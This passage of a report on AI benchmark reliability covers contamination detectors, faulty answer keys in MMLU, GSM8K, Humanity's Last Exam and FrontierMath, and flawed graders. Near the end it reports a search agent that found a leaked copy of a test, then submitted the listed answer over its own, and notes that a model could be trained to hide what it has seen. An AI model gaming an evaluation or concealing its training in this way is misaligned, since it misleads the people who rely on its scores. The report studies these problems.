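Oren and colleagues developed a test that, unlike the methods above, has a known rate of false alarms. It relies on the order of the items in the published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file won't tend to assign it a higher probability than any other order. A model that trained on the file may do so because it has memorised the order.

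The tester joins the items into one long text in the published order and asks the model for the log-probability of the whole text. The tester then shuffles the items m times and repeats the measurement for each shuffle. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles that are likelier than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the tester tries 99 shuffles and the published order is more likely than all of them. Then p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be one of 100 random orders, with a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. If three shuffles are more likely than the published order, p is 0.04.

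With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01, and very small values would take billions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into consecutive blocks and shuffle the items within each one. For block i they calculate

sᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of the sᵢ is above zero. This version can give tiny p-values with only a few dozen shuffles per block, because it combines small effects from many blocks.

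To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. The method did not detect the three sets included only once, which had p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. Every set included ten or more times had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. In further trials, the method became fairly reliable at about four copies.

They then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and two older models on eight public benchmarks. As a control, they included BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, and the test correctly did not flag it. They found little sign of widespread verbatim contamination. The most suspicious result was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC-Challenge, with p = 0.001. With about 30 tests, a cautious threshold would be 0.05 / 30, or roughly 0.0017, so even this result is borderline.

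*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of models in many languages, applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks and got a very different result. With a threshold of 0.001, it found contamination in every model tested except the base version of Gemma. The difference may be real, since the two studies used different benchmarks and models. But the method fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, and if the file keeps those together, any model may assign that order a higher probability than a random one. The clean result for the Gemma base model suggests that question order isn't the whole explanation.

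Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with MMLU, where they suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject files were not in arbitrary order. They ask test-makers to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did. This takes almost no effort and would let outsiders use the order-based check with more confidence. The check would still miss paraphrases, and it would probably miss items that a developer had mixed individually into a larger training set, since the original order would be gone.

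### How reliable are the detectors?

Researchers usually test detectors using large samples of text and models whose training data are public. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three newer methods on 25 models in conditions closer to a real audit. The methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many weak signs of familiarity and compares the suspect items with similar items that the model has certainly not seen. It worked well when the two sets were alike. But it flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP as seen for all three sizes of OLMo 2, which had not been trained on them. This is probably because those questions differ from the test questions in style or difficulty, and the method counted that difference as evidence of training.

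Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a small model write the matching unseen set, so a real one isn't needed. With 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, the imitation was poor and only 12 of 32 results were right, compared with 23 when nearly the full dataset was used. CoDeC, the remaining method, checks whether a model becomes more confident after being shown another item from the same dataset, which usually happens when the material is unfamiliar. It gave similar scores to the training and test halves of the same dataset, so it couldn't identify which half a model had seen.

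Even 60% may overstate how well these methods work. In the OLMo 2 trial, the model had trained on the data in only three of the 18 cases, so a detector that always answered "not seen" would have been right 15 times. LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times and CoDeC nine times. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that the methods can support a developer's account of its training data but can't replace one.

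### When is contamination detectable at all?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, an August paper, ask what any detector could achieve. An audit that finds nothing may mean that the benchmark is clean, or that the audit was too weak to find anything. Their theorem relates the strength of an audit to three quantities:

- α is the share of the test items that the model has seen.
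- m is the number of items that the auditor examines.
- ρ (rho) measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items.

For a given observation y, such as the average log-probability of an item, let P₀(y) be its probability for an unseen item and P₁(y) its probability for a seen one. Then ρ² is the average of (P₁(y) / P₀(y) − 1)² over unseen items. If the model behaves identically on both, ρ is zero and no number of items will help. Otherwise the outcome depends on the product α × ρ × √m. When that product is close to zero, no method that uses these observations can do noticeably better than raising alarms at random. More exactly,

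detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

If a model has seen 5% of a 1,000-item test, ρ is 0.5, and the auditor accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the right-hand side is about 0.52. Even an ideal audit would therefore miss the contamination at least about 48% of the time. This limit is generous, since the paper's approximation for the best possible test gives a detection rate of only about 20%.

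An auditor can't measure ρ directly, but can measure how well a particular score separates seen from unseen items. The paper calls this the efficacy, e, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. The number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection, with 5% false alarms, is roughly

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

For a score with an efficacy of 0.5, this gives:

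| Share of the test that the model has seen | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 100 |
| 20% | about 620 |
| 10% | about 2,470 |
| 5% | about 9,890 |
| 1% | about 247,000 |

An auditor who used this score on all 1,319 items in the GSM8K test could reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least about 14% of them.

The experiments partly support the theory. To get cases with known answers, the researchers split collections of text at random and trained small open models further on one half. In nine cases, a classifier that read only the text could not distinguish the halves, so any detectable difference came from training. The formula underestimated the number of items needed in all nine, and audits that should have succeeded 80% of the time succeeded between 1% and 74% of the time. A replacement method that simulates the actual audit achieved success rates between 78.5%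 and 92% in eight cases and gave no recommended number in the ninth. The smaller numbers in the table are therefore probably too low.

In another experiment, the researchers added 200 SQuAD questions to the training data of a very small model, with four copies of each. Exact copies left the clearest trace, at 1.01 standard deviations. The trace was 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words scrambled, and answers without the questions left no measurable trace. The paper also proposes a way to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of items seen. That minimum was zero in every trial, and the researchers estimate that a useful minimum would require between 3,500 and 79,000 items per group.

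All of this work used small, older models, and current ones may behave differently. It also relied on items the model was known to have seen and others it was known not to have seen. An outsider examining a closed model rarely has either, so can't calculate how well a detection method works on it without further assumptions. An auditor who reports "no evidence of contamination" should at least say what share of the test would have had to leak for the audit to detect it.

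### Writing a new version of the test

An auditor can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score falls. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, GSM1k. A team at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models.

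The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

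Memorised questions were probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, but there were exceptions. One model with a large drop assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded the steps of solutions, and the researchers who measured the drops suspect that this grader passed on information about GSM8K. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. A developer can also raise a model's score on a test without training on it, by choosing whichever checkpoint scores best.

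Newer work makes the good result for the leading models harder to interpret. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the half left out of the extra training. New problems in the same style would presumably have shown no drop, even though the extra training had raised the score by about 20 points. Accuracy on a different set of mystery stories stayed at about 28%, which suggests the model had not become better at such reasoning in general. That is weak evidence, though, because guessing gives about 24% and those stories may have been too hard for the model.

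A repeat of the experiment used a more realistic amount of exposure, with four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples. By the end of training, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than copies trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the copy trained without duplicates got worse. Duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic. The gains from MBPP duplicates extended to a different programming test, which looks more like real learning.

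Equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k therefore support the claim that a model can solve school word problems of this type. They don't show whether practice on such problems has made the model look better at mathematics than it is. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark alongside each main one, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. If only the main score rises, the improvement is probably narrow.

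### What could developers report?

Developers hold the training data, so they can measure its overlap with a test and publish the result. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, with results published before September 2024, and found that nine developers gave adequate information on overlap. EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and the BigCode project had released their training data under open licences, so anyone could search it for a test. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple had published overlap statistics and described their method. Some of this information became public only after the researchers contacted the developers. The other 21 developers reported scores on public tests without adequate information on overlap. For current models, the overlap indicator in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better guide.

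The standard for "adequate" was low. The researchers checked whether a developer had published a meaningful figure and explained its method, but not whether the method was sound. GPT-4 passed, although the same paper uses the model's Codeforces results as a warning. Apple passed because it had filtered test items out of its training data, which the researchers counted as reporting zero overlap. Such filters catch few reworded copies, so a reported zero may mean only that no exact copies remained.

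The paper proposes that any developer reporting results on a public test should release its training data, publish overlap statistics for that test, or both. It compares this to expecting statisticians to publish confidence intervals with their estimates. Developers would choose their own method for now. The researchers had earlier asked developers to adopt a common protocol, with shared tests and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others had an incentive to join.

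They consider four alternatives and recommend using them alongside disclosure:

- Detection from the outside can serve as a check on a developer's figures, but a developer could train a model to hide what it has seen.
- Private tests are much less likely to leak, but the public has to trust whoever runs them.
- New questions are safe only until developers train on more recent data, and replacing them regularly costs money and makes scores harder to compare over time.
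- Canary strings help only if test-makers use them consistently and nobody removes them.

Published statistics also require trust, because outsiders can't recalculate them without the training data. Open data remove this problem, and they allowed people outside the Olmo team to find the ZebraLogic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that such discoveries will discourage openness, because a developer that publishes its data exposes its mistakes, while competitors with secret data may have made the same ones.

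## What gaps in procedures, benchmarks and scenarios has openness revealed?

Anyone who can download a test can find the mistakes in it, so test-makers run the same risk as developers who publish their training data. The Columbia paper counts this as a benefit because it helps researchers fix gaps in procedures, benchmarks and scenarios. Gaps in procedures are problems in how people run or grade a test, gaps in benchmarks are faulty questions or answers, and gaps in scenarios are uses that nobody has tested.

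There is good evidence that openness has revealed flaws in benchmarks, since outsiders have found many faulty questions by reading released items. The evidence on procedures is mixed, because some faults came to light only through private files. Most evidence on missing scenarios comes from surveys of published reports, and these surveys don't require any test data.

### How a wrong answer key distorts a score

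Let ε be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and b the share of wrongly keyed items on which the model happens to give the keyed answer. Then

score = (1 − ε) × a + ε × b

If the answer key is wrong on 6% of items, a model that is always right scores 94%. A model that scores 96% on the same test must have matched the key on at least a third of the wrongly keyed items, or 20 out of 60 on a test of 1,000. It may have memorised the key, or it may share a misconception with whoever wrote it.

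Wrong answer keys also hide differences between good models. If two models answer 99% and 97% of questions correctly and never match a wrong key, they score 93.1% and 91.2%. The second model makes three times as many real mistakes as the first, but its apparent error rate is only about 1.3 times as high.

The 94% ceiling assumes that the answer key is clearly wrong on the faulty items, but many of them are only ambiguous, and a model can often guess what the question-writer meant.

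### MMLU: 14 experts and 5,700 questions

MMLU has 14,042 questions, which students helped to collect from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of them, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the answer key listed that option. They looked up the original source where they could find it.

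More than 9% of the questions they checked had an error, but the estimate for the whole test is 6.49%. The sample gives every subject equal weight although some have far more questions than others, so the estimate weights each subject by its size:

error rate = sum over subjects of (questions in subject / questions in test) × (error rate in subject)

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions. One virology item suggested sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In some long college chemistry questions, part of the question had become option A, and the real option D was missing. The key for one logic question marked a formula correct and an equivalent one wrong, though they differed only in their brackets. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that was not included.

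Experts can disagree about what counts as an error. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators in five error-prone subjects. Agreement on whether a question was faulty at all ranged from 0.64 to a perfect 1. It was 0.67 in virology, so the 57% error rate for that subject is uncertain.

The effect on scores was large. Ten leading models got between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions. The effect on rankings is much less clear than the paper suggests. It reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology, but the earlier rank comes from HELM's much longer list of models and the later one from a list of ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to joint first with three others. Only 43 of the 100 sampled questions were sound, so 93% means 40 right answers and 86% means 37. All ten models were within three questions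 of each other, so the corrected test can't show which is best at virology.

Faulty questions can't explain another of the reported changes. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions. If a share e of the questions is faulty, the lowest possible score on the rest is (0.91 − e) / (1 − e). Even at virology's error rate, that would be 79%. The two scores must have come from runs that differed in some way, such as the prompt or how often the model refused to answer.

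In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key. That is plausible, but many of the law questions assume American law without saying so, and models may have matched the key by making the same assumption.

### GSM8K: between 2% and 9% faulty

GSM8K's school mathematics problems are easy for current models, so almost every remaining failure is interesting. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, set out to learn whether those failures were the models' fault. They gave questions from fifteen older tests to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong keys. These are four of the tests:

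| Test | Questions sampled | Faulty | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| DROP | 250 | 47 | 28.4 | 6.6 |

About half of the apparent errors on GSM8K came from flaws in the test. The rest were real model errors, as were nearly all those on high school mathematics. Developers had begun to drop GSM8K from their announcements because they thought the remaining errors were just noise. Vendrow and colleagues object that this removes the pressure to make models fully reliable on easy tasks.

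Models can score above 91% on GSM8K despite its 9% fault rate, because they often match the answer key on faulty questions. The sample had 27 faulty questions, but cleaning it removed only about five errors per model, so the models had evidently matched the key on roughly 22 of them. Only one of the 27 had a wrong key. The rest were badly written, such as a problem that gives a farmer ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next, and the models could often guess the intended answer. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

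This cleaning method is biased because reviewers read only the questions that some model got "wrong". They can find answer keys that unfairly penalise models, but not ones that unfairly reward them. If every model has learned the same wrong answer as the key, nobody reviews the question. Vendrow and colleagues accept that their counts are therefore lower bounds. Experts who read a random sample, as was done for MMLU, can find both kinds of mistake.

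A full revision called GSM8K-Platinum followed. It keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 test problems, a cut of 8.3%, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026). *KisMATH* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found a much lower rate of flawed problems, 2%. It took 1,000 GSM8K problems, reviewed those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key, and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. A single strong model usually picks the intended reading of an ambiguous question, so few of these questions reach a human reviewer.

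### Do corrected keys change who wins?

Correcting a benchmark's labels raises some systems' scores more than others. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines tests in which a system must pick the right dictionary meaning of a word. Successive label corrections raised the scores of leading language models by ten points, while older, specially trained systems gained barely one point from the study's own round of corrections. Once systems score above 90% on this test, label errors largely determine their ranking.

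*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) ranked 34 image models on mislabeled ImageNet photographs. With corrected labels, simpler models tended to beat more powerful ones, perhaps because the powerful ones had learned the labeling mistakes. But the comparison used at most 1,428 photographs, all chosen because their labels were wrong, so it doesn't show that the ranking on the whole test would reverse.

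### Hard tests attract bad questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions written by specialists. Its organisers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, designed the test so that the leading models of the time would fail it.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and human experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the test's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

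The organisers then ran their own check of questions in these fields and revised their paper. They estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 18%, or 25% under a stricter counting method closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides therefore disagree less than it appears from the headline figures. Neither figure applies to the mathematics questions, the largest group in the test.

Selecting questions that models fail is a plausible cause of the high error rate. Let w be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, f₁ the share of those that the models "fail", and f₂ the share of sound questions that they fail. Among the questions that survive the selection,

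share with a wrong key = (w × f₁) / (w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₂)

Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models fail 95% of those. If the models also fail 40% of the sound questions, 11% of the questions kept because models fail them have a wrong key. If the models improve and fail only 10% of the sound questions, that share rises to 33%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the questions that models fail need more thorough checking as the models improve.

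OpenAI has twice found faulty items in SWE-bench, a programming test in which each item is a real bug report from a software project and the grader runs a set of tests on the model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 items. It rejected about two thirds, mostly because the report was too vague or the tests could reject a valid fix, and helped release 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 items it had rechecked from those 500.

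The same selection effect inflates that figure, because the 138 were items that o3 had failed to solve consistently. About 82 items were faulty, or 16% of the whole test. If all of those reject correct fixes, an always-correct model would score about 84%, and a much higher score would be a reason to suspect memorisation. OpenAI stopped using the test for its leading models and advised other developers to do the same.

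### A private test with more errors than the public ones

Outsiders would have struggled to find most of these mistakes without seeing the test items. However, keeping a test private doesn't make it more accurate, and its owner can find errors without outside help. For example, the research group Epoch AI has published only twelve problems from FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the set, second reviews had found errors in about one problem in 20.

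The real error rate was much higher. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags seemed valid. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. In its example, GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from about 35% to about 72.5%. The blog is a weak source, but the jump is plausible because 19 of the 50 problems in that tier had been corrected or removed.

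Epoch AI took about 19 months to find these errors. A public release might have exposed them sooner, since thousands of mathematicians could have tried the problems. But it might also have made little difference, since MMLU was public for years before anyone checked it systematically, and FrontierMath's problems can take a specialist hours or days. A strong model may have been a better tool for finding the errors. When Gema and colleagues asked models to find the errors in MMLU in 2024, Claude 3 Opus with access to reference texts caught up to 84% of them, but raised so many false alarms that its overall results were poor. Two years later, models could flag errors in research mathematics and were usually right.

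### Faults in running and grading the tests

A faulty grader can produce a wrong score even if the test items are perfect. Tests of AI agents are especially prone to this error because the agent has to change something, such as a file or a booking, and software has to judge whether the change is right.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which a group of researchers published in July 2025, asks two main questions about such a test. Can an agent complete the task only if it has the ability in question? And does a passing grade mean that it completed the task? Several well-known tests did badly:

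- TAU-bench tests customer service agents. Some of its airline tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks.
- KernelBench asks models to write fast code for graphics chips. Its grader didn't try enough unusual inputs, and overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31%.
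- OSWorld has agents use ordinary computer programs. Some websites changed their layout after its release, and the grader could no longer find the parts of the page it had to check. In the browser tasks, this led to scores that were about 28% too low.

These findings are good evidence that release is valuable. The TAU-bench fault is in the rule for passing, and a reviewer could find it by reading the code and running an agent that does nothing. The OSWorld case shows that a test can become faulty after publication even if no one changes it.

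Another common kind of grader is a language model that compares an answer with the key. Omni-Judge, a model built to grade competition mathematics, disagreed with GPT-5 mini about some answers on a cleaned set of problems. Experts who reviewed those disagreements found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of them. They could check because the problems, answers and grades were all available. The figure isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate, since it excludes cases where the two graders agreed.

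Some faults leave almost no trace in public files. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) describes what went wrong in his own pilot study, in which he asked five families of models to write reports on 30 chest X-ray studies using two prompts, A and B (300 calls in all). He started the audit after noticing discrepancies while correcting the manuscript.

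The most serious fault was in the calls to Claude. The program had made its own copy of a default prompt, C, when it started. A later instruction replaced the prompt in the original place but not in the copy, and the program kept using the copy. All 60 Claude calls therefore went out with prompt C, while the file names and tables said A or B. Any difference between Claude's A and B results was only variation between runs of the same prompt. (Kozłowski inferred this from the code, because the requests themselves no longer existed.)

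Other faults were that four X-rays had reached the models with black and white reversed, the 30 studies came from only 28 patients, and three reports were empty or missing. The program also mishandled missing results. It deleted them from each list separately, cut the lists to the same length and compared them position by position. If one list has no result for case 2, its second entry is case 3, and the program compares different cases from there on.

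When Kozłowski matched the results by case and finding instead, 20 of the 45 comparisons between pairs of conditions were statistically significant after Holm's correction, up from 18. He still withdrew the performance claims, because reanalysis couldn't make up for the missing comparison between prompts. The models' reports were also graded by software that nobody had checked against human readers.

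Openness did little to reveal these problems. Kozłowski, working alone, audited his own small project with access to private files, and nobody has repeated the audit. The public archive still contained old model names and tables after he had corrected the manuscript, and it lacked the code that connected to each company's models. The patient records were confidential. An outsider with only the archive would have had trouble tracing the prompt error. Saved copies of the prompts as sent would have exposed the error immediately, and he could have published them without the X-rays.

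### Which uses has nobody tested?

Researchers usually look for missing scenarios by listing the ones that people have tested. HELM did this in 2022, when developers mostly chose their own tests. The Stanford team drew up a grid of 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team could fill 98 of the grid's 112 cells, or 87.5%.

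Before HELM, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16. Some prominent models had no scenarios in common. HELM evaluated 30 models and raised the average to 96%. Its grid also made the remaining gaps easier to see, and HELM names neglected dialects of English as one example.

HELM found the shortage of shared tests by comparing published results, which did not require the test items. Filling in the missing results did require them, because the team had to run every model on the same questions. The shortage has since returned in developers' announcements. Most of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's releases, as the third section described.

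Released questions can reveal narrower gaps within a test. A lawyer who reads the questions in MMLU's general-sounding "Professional law" category will see that they are about American law. Gema and colleagues found a similar slant elsewhere, including in a virology question about "the Latino population" that makes sense only in the United States.

Translated tests can also contain faults that exist in only one language. In a multilingual set of mathematics problems, reviewers found a German version in which someone works "35 weeks per week" where the English has 35 hours. A Russian version left out the word "annual" from a question about salary, but the key still expected the annual figure, so a model that gave the monthly salary would get no credit. If translation spoils 5% of the items, a model that is equally good in both languages can score up to five points lower in one of them, and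 a reader who sees only the averages will blame the model. Native speakers can find such faults quickly if they have the items, but a survey of reports would not reveal them.

Harm to society is harder to cover with test questions. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 sources published later, 152 of them entirely by third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label and moderate data.

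The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But only the developer knows some facts, such as where the training data came from and what moderators experienced. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators cared about them.

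The contrast between developers and third parties partly results from how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They included developers' general release reports whatever the subject, but found third-party papers by searching for these seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so those papers were likely to cover the subjects well. This problem doesn't affect the decline in developers' own reporting, but the decline doesn't prove that developers test less than before, since a company may run a test without reporting it.

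Evaluations of models with public weights have a further gap, because a test of the model as released may reveal little about what it can do after somebody retrains it. Anyone who downloads such a model can modify it, use it without supervision and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to these risks. They then looked at 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

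This is a demanding standard, and developers could hardly have been expected to follow approaches RAND had not yet published. The result is still striking because open weights let any outsider run the missing tests, provided they have the time, money and interest.

### Did anyone repair the faults?

Most of the discoveries led to some kind of repair, but seldom to a corrected version that replaced the original everywhere.

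| Fault | What exposed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys in MMLU | Released items and key | The auditors published a checked subset and left MMLU's own labels as they were |
| Faulty problems in GSM8K | Released items, plus models' answers | Outsiders published a cleaned version |
| Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam | Released items and key | The organisers checked and revised their paper; outsiders published cleaned versions |
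| Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified | Released items and code, plus models' answers | OpenAI abandoned the test |
| Errors in FrontierMath | The owner's private files | The owner corrected the test and published new scores |
| Wrong prompt in the radiology pilot | The author's private files | The author withdrew his claims and published a correction |
| Few shared scenarios before HELM | Published results | HELM ran the missing tests |
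| Thin reporting on social impact | Developers' reports | Reporting on bias and environmental impact had been declining |

Outsiders can correct their own copy of a test, but they can't make anyone use it. GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K, has found users. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting*, from November 2026, grades the same model answers against both versions, which takes almost no extra work and shows readers how much the corrections matter. In other cases, faults survive in newer tests. Gema and colleagues found some of MMLU's errors in MMLU-Pro, even though its developers had reviewed the questions they reused.

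Competing corrections also make scores harder to compare. Humanity's Last Exam now exists as the original, as FutureHouse's vetted selection of biology and chemistry questions, and as the revision in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The revisers all work at Alibaba, many of them on the team that develops the Qwen models, so they are revising the answer key for an exam that their own models take. They may well have done careful work, and a developer has the staff and models for it, but readers can check for favouritism only if the revisers publish every change with a reason and someone rescores rival models under the original and revised keys.

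A benchmark's owner can correct it more easily than outsiders can. Epoch AI could replace FrontierMath's answer key, keep the name with a version number and publish new scores where it had published the old ones. Epoch AI says that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Other outsiders can't verify most of the 135 corrections because the problems remain private. MMLU's corrections are public, but its users are free to ignore them.

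## What does publishing a test cost, and can a private test be checked?

Publishing MMLU let experts find its mistakes, but it also made the questions and answers available to anyone collecting training data. A test-maker has to weigh these effects before release, because nobody can take back a file that others have downloaded. If the test stays private, outsiders have to trust its owner. Several arrangements between fully public and fully private reduce the trust they need, though none removes it.

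### What happens to a test after release

The best-known drawback of publishing a test is that later models train on its questions, and outsiders then struggle to tell whether a model is recalling answers or working them out. Popular questions also spread well beyond the original file. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The results contained the correct answer for 25.3%, but that is weaker evidence of a leak, since an ordinary page about virology can contain the answer to a virology question.

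Items can also leak through testing. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for private testing, cites a survey of papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About 42% of the papers may have sent test items to the company under terms that allowed it to train on them. That came to 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the items.

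A developer can also tune a model to a public test by repeatedly keeping the version that scores best. After enough rounds, part of that version's score comes from luck on those particular questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that publishing the metric may be enough to encourage this, even if the questions stay private.

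Test-makers also keep items private for reasons unrelated to scores. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may contain harmful information. HELM withholds some medical items to comply with rules on health data. The test-maker may also not own the items, as with the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. Some of these reasons still apply after a test is retired and contamination no longer matters, because patient records are still private and attack methods may still work.

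### Agents that look up the answers

A model with web search can find a published answer during the test, even if it never saw the item in training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, Scale AI, 2025) measured how often this happened when three Perplexity search agents took Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions). The team logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of the test on Hugging Face.

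About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were contaminated for each agent, compared with about 1% in SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA. In one log, an agent found a copy that a third party had uploaded, compared its own answer with the listed answer, and submitted the listed answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher.

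That comparison could mislead, because the contaminated questions may have been easier. The team blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for the most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, although the first comparison had shown no benefit on that test.

If the 15% means percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam is 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. That is small compared with OpenAI o3's 2.2-point lead over o4-mini on that test, but the estimate covers only one website. In further trials, Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain. Scores also fell when the agents could use only pages dated before the test's release. Later pages evidently helped, but the experiment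 can't separate the effect of copied answers from that of legitimate new information. Some pages lack the date that the filter relies on.

In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure therefore describes one company's products in mid-2025 and is a poor guide to current agents. Scale AI also runs private leaderboards, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public tests leak. It did release the complete logs of the experiments, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that shared logs can spread test items further.

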